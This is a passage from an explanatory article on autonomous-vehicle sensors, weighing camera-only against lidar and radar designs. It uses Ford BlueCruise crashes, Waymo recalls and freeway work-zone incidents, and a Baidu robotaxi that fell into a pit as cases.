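With these numbers, braking only when both sensors detect an obstacle is better than braking when either one does, unless a missed obstacle is more than about 5,000 times as bad as false braking. As with the braking threshold, the maker of a driver assistance system has more reason to require both sensors to agree than a robotaxi company does.

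The figure of 1 in 10,000 also depends on the sensors failing independently. Thick fog can impair both, and a plank lying flat may be too small for either to detect. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, the car will miss about 1 obstacle in 900. If half do, it will miss about 1 in 200, half as many as with one sensor. Adding sensors does not correct errors in the planner, such as misunderstanding a lane closure after the sensors have measured the cones.

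Software can give less weight to a sensor when conditions impair it, rather than apply a fixed rule. For example, if a lidar detects 99% of real obstacles and 0.1% of lookalikes, a lidar detection multiplies the odds of a real obstacle by 990. If a clear camera image shows nothing there, that divides the odds by about 100. An initial probability of 1 in 50,000 then becomes about 1 in 5,000. But if glare has raised the camera's miss rate to 50%, its failure to detect anything only halves the odds, and the probability is about 1 in 100. If missing an obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake in the glare but not when the image is clear. This requires the software to detect that glare is affecting the camera.

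### Musk's case against more sensors

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that a camera-only car with superhuman safety would be very difficult to build in the near term. Elon Musk replied in August 2025, "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention," according to Asianet Newsable. He asked which sensor should take priority when their readings conflict, and said that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to improve safety.

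Disagreement between sensors is a real engineering problem, as the table shows, but it can also show that one of them is wrong. When glare blinds the camera in a camera-only car, the car has no second measurement to compare with the camera's. Musk also said that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because of sensor contention. Three months later, Waymo began offering some customers fully autonomous freeway rides, according to *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025). Waymo has since suspended these rides twice because of work zones, and the causes it gave NHTSA after the first suspension do not include conflicting sensors.

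His other argument, that radar adds more noise than useful information, can be true if the software combines the data badly. Suppose a camera locates an obstacle to within 10 cm sideways and a radar only to within 2 m. Simply averaging the two would give an error of about 1 m, ten times the camera's error. If the software weights each measurement by its accuracy, the error stays just under 10 cm, and the car can still use the radar's much better measurement of distance. But weighting won't help if the software attributes a bridge's radar echo to a truck beneath it.

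Musk told Fred Lambert of Electrek that high-resolution radar would help but did not exist. Lambert pointed him to high-definition radars that did exist, and says Musk did not respond to that point. Musk also overruled some Tesla engineers who reportedly disagreed with removing the radar and warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

The evidence on noise is mixed. In the occupancy results described earlier, a network with cameras and conventional radar scored no better than the best camera-only network, which supports Musk's low opinion of ordinary radar. But complaints about false braking rose after Tesla removed the radar. Complaints should have fallen if radar had been the main source of noise, although news coverage may have inflated their number.

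### Replies from other companies

Dolgov agrees that cameras are a reasonable choice for matching human performance or building "an assist product", since people drive with their eyes. For driverless cars, however, he argues that weak sensing makes safety level off too early, and that each further step in reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly ten times as much effort as the last.

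He illustrated this with recordings from Waymo's cars. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera image showed almost nothing, while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. Another car's wipers could not remove a tree branch stuck on it, so the car used its other sensors to return to the depot. These examples show that lidar can compensate for a blinded camera, but because Waymo chose them, they don't show how often this is necessary.

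Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard engineering, also considers lidar and radar important for safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*). Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said he preferred Waymo's approach to Tesla's because lidar still works where a camera is "completely blinded" (Fortune, 2025). The Fords in the crashes described below had no lidar. Khosrowshahi, whose partners all combine lidar, radar and cameras, thinks a camera-only car could eventually reach superhuman safety.

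The dispute is also about cost. Dolgov said each of Waymo's six hardware generations had been drastically cheaper than the one before, so a decision based on today's lidar prices would soon be out of date. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo car will soon cost about $60,000, and estimates that a Tesla robotaxi would cost about $20,000 less. If a robotaxi lasts 300,000 km, the difference is about 7 cents per kilometre. A private buyer pays for the sensors upfront and drives less, but a driver assistance system can work with fewer sensors.

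Xpeng has dropped lidar, while Aito and Xiaomi have extended it to cheaper versions of their cars. These choices also reflect price, marketing and the computing power available in the car, so they are weak evidence about whether lidar makes cars safer. A carmaker that sells the same model with and without lidar could provide much better evidence by publishing how often each version misses an obstacle.

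### Ford BlueCruise and stationary cars

The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in which a 2022 Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night. In the Philadelphia work-zone crash described earlier, the car was travelling at about 72 mph (117 km/h). In the other, on 24 February 2024, the car hit a Honda CR-V in the centre lane of a San Antonio motorway at about 75 mph (120 km/h). In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision.

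Each Ford had a forward camera, a mid-range forward radar and four short-range radars. In Philadelphia, the car recorded data for the last two seconds before impact on the vehicle it was treating as the one ahead. At first this was a moving car, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. The system registered the stationary Hyundai Elantra as the vehicle ahead only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 15 m away.

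The camera system never identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from the radar. The detection's confidence level was too low for the software to request emergency braking. By then, braking at 7 m/s² for 0.4 seconds would have slowed the car by only 10 km/h. The radar may have received echoes from the Elantra earlier, but the module did not record objects other than the vehicle ahead.

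Ford's cruise control would not have braked for the Elantra even if the radar had detected it much earlier, because the system ignores stationary objects at high speed. The threshold is 65 mph according to the NTSB, but 62 mph (100 km/h) according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). Both cars were travelling faster than that. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this limit.

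Emergency braking has no such speed limit for vehicles ahead, but it requires a high-confidence detection based on combined radar and camera data. Forward collision warning can respond to radar alone, but only for moving objects. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems combining radar and cameras to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake when traveling at high speed in the dark.

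In the Philadelphia crash, the system therefore detected the obstacle late and then rejected what was probably a correct radar signal. In San Antonio, the car recorded less data, and it is unclear whether the radar detected the Honda. According to ArcaMax, Ford emphasised that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" in BlueCruise. If the equipment worked as designed, the system was limited by its design, and a working radar was not enough to overcome those limits.

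Braking on a less certain signal could still have saved lives, even if the car detected the obstacle too late to stop. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph that began braking at full strength 45 m from a stationary vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph (63 km/h). Citing a study of rear-end crashes, the NTSB put the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. However, braking that hard for a false alarm would be dangerous.

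NHTSA's investigation suggests that the problem extends beyond these two crashes. The agency found four more frontal collisions in which a Ford with driver assistance hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. It also reviewed 2,004 non-crash reports and found a trend of drivers alleging that the cruise control had failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle, often forcing them to brake hard. The reports don't include mileage, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. In March 2026 NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending, according to Shepardson.

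The vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia were upright cars, and the Honda probably had its hazard lights flashing. An overturned truck would be harder for the camera to recognise, so a system that requires the camera and radar to agree would be even less likely to brake for it.

### Poles, chains and gates

Robotaxis with lidar differ from driver assistance systems in more than their sensors. Waymo's fifth-generation system has five lidars, six radars and 29 cameras. The cars also use detailed maps of a limited area, and remote staff can help when the software can't determine what to do. On city streets they travel much more slowly than a car on a motorway, so they need less distance to stop. A driver assistance system may have to work on roads its maker has never mapped, but it has a driver who can take over at once.

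Despite these advantages, Waymo has recalled its cars over low-speed collisions with a utility pole and with chains and gates (The American Bazaar, 2026). Missing lidar data probably does not explain the pole collision, because with points 0.1° apart, a pole 30 cm wide would have about 17 points across it in each row at a distance of 10 m. The car had detected the pole, and Waymo attributed the collision, which happened in Phoenix in May 2024, to software that had given the pole a low "damage score" and so underestimated the harm from hitting it. The map also lacked a hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface.

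The chains and gates are harder to classify. They are thin, and software that removes stray lidar points may remove the few that land on a chain. But a car at 10 mph (16 km/h) can stop in about 4 m. At that distance the same lidar has rows 7 mm apart, so even a chain 1 cm thick would normally return some points. Filtering or misjudgment is therefore more likely than a complete lack of data, but it isn't possible to tell which caused a particular collision without the car's logs.

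### The pit in Chongqing

On 6 August 2025, an Apollo Go robotaxi run by the Chinese company Baidu fell into a three-metre-deep construction pit in Chongqing. The passenger was unharmed, and bystanders lowered a ladder to help her out, according to The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing*. Witnesses said that barricades and warning signs surrounded the site, but it was unclear whether the car had hit a barrier first.

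Gulf News' *Autonomous Baidu taxi plunges into construction pit, sparks safety debate in China* says Reuters confirmed the location but could not determine how the car got into the pit. The car may have failed to detect the barricades, or detected them and driven through a gap. If somebody had moved a barricade, the pit may have been the only obstacle left to detect.

A pit is difficult for lidar to detect because nothing rises from the road. If a lidar mounted 2 m above the ground is 20 m from a pit 4 m long, a pulse that just clears the near edge strikes the far wall only 40 cm below the road surface. The rest of the pit is out of view. Software that looks only for solid objects above the surface may find nothing, so it also has to detect gaps in the road. The barricades should have been much easier to detect, which makes the cause important, but Baidu does not appear to have published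 it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's most serious recent problem is with work zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cars that entered closed sections of freeway in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane.

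Waymo said that in the Bay Area cases its software may have failed to recognise the work zone, or may have wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. None of the incidents caused a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, so the cars had probably detected the cones well enough to steer between them but had not treated the lane beyond as closed. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the closure signs, whose wording lidar does not detect.

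One passenger, Elliot Slade, described a similar ride along Highway 101 in May. His car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", he said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Entering a closed lane is dangerous even without a collision, because workers and machines may be in the lane and a car that treats the road as open may not slow down.

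The clusters also show that failures can be correlated across a fleet. If one human driver misreads a closure, the next will probably read it correctly. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so several can misinterpret the same layout in a single night. Adding sensors to every car would not make these errors independent, because the cars would still interpret the layout in much the same way.

Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its cars capable of driverless freeway travel. In June it updated their software to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car may be in one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available. These changes mostly address how the cars interpret their surroundings and plan their driving, which is consistent with the sensors having worked.

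Even after the update, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Another Waymo tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

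Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets, although the order applied only to California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Another recall followed (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). It is not yet clear whether the cars in November failed to recognise the closure or recognised it but prioritised something else.

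### Waymo's crash rates

Despite these incidents, Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles (435 million km) up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

These figures come from Waymo's own comparison and cover many versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions. Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public in California until November 2025, so most of the miles were probably on slower streets. The rates also measure the whole service, including its maps and remote staff, so they can't show how much lidar contributed.

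Electrek compares Waymo's record with that of Tesla's camera-only robotaxis, which it says crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. It cites the difference as support for Dolgov's argument about sensors. But Tesla's fleet is small and new, and the two companies also use different software and maps and operate in different areas.

Crash rates are an especially poor measure of how cars handle closed lanes. None of the work-zone entries that Waymo reported caused a collision, so they would not have changed its crash rates, even though regulators judged the behaviour dangerous enough to ban. The rates also don't measure how often the cars met unusual obstacles. At the earlier rate of one every 50,000 km, Waymo's fleet would have met about 8,700 of them. The number it detected too late or misjudged would be far better evidence of what its extra sensors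 achieve.
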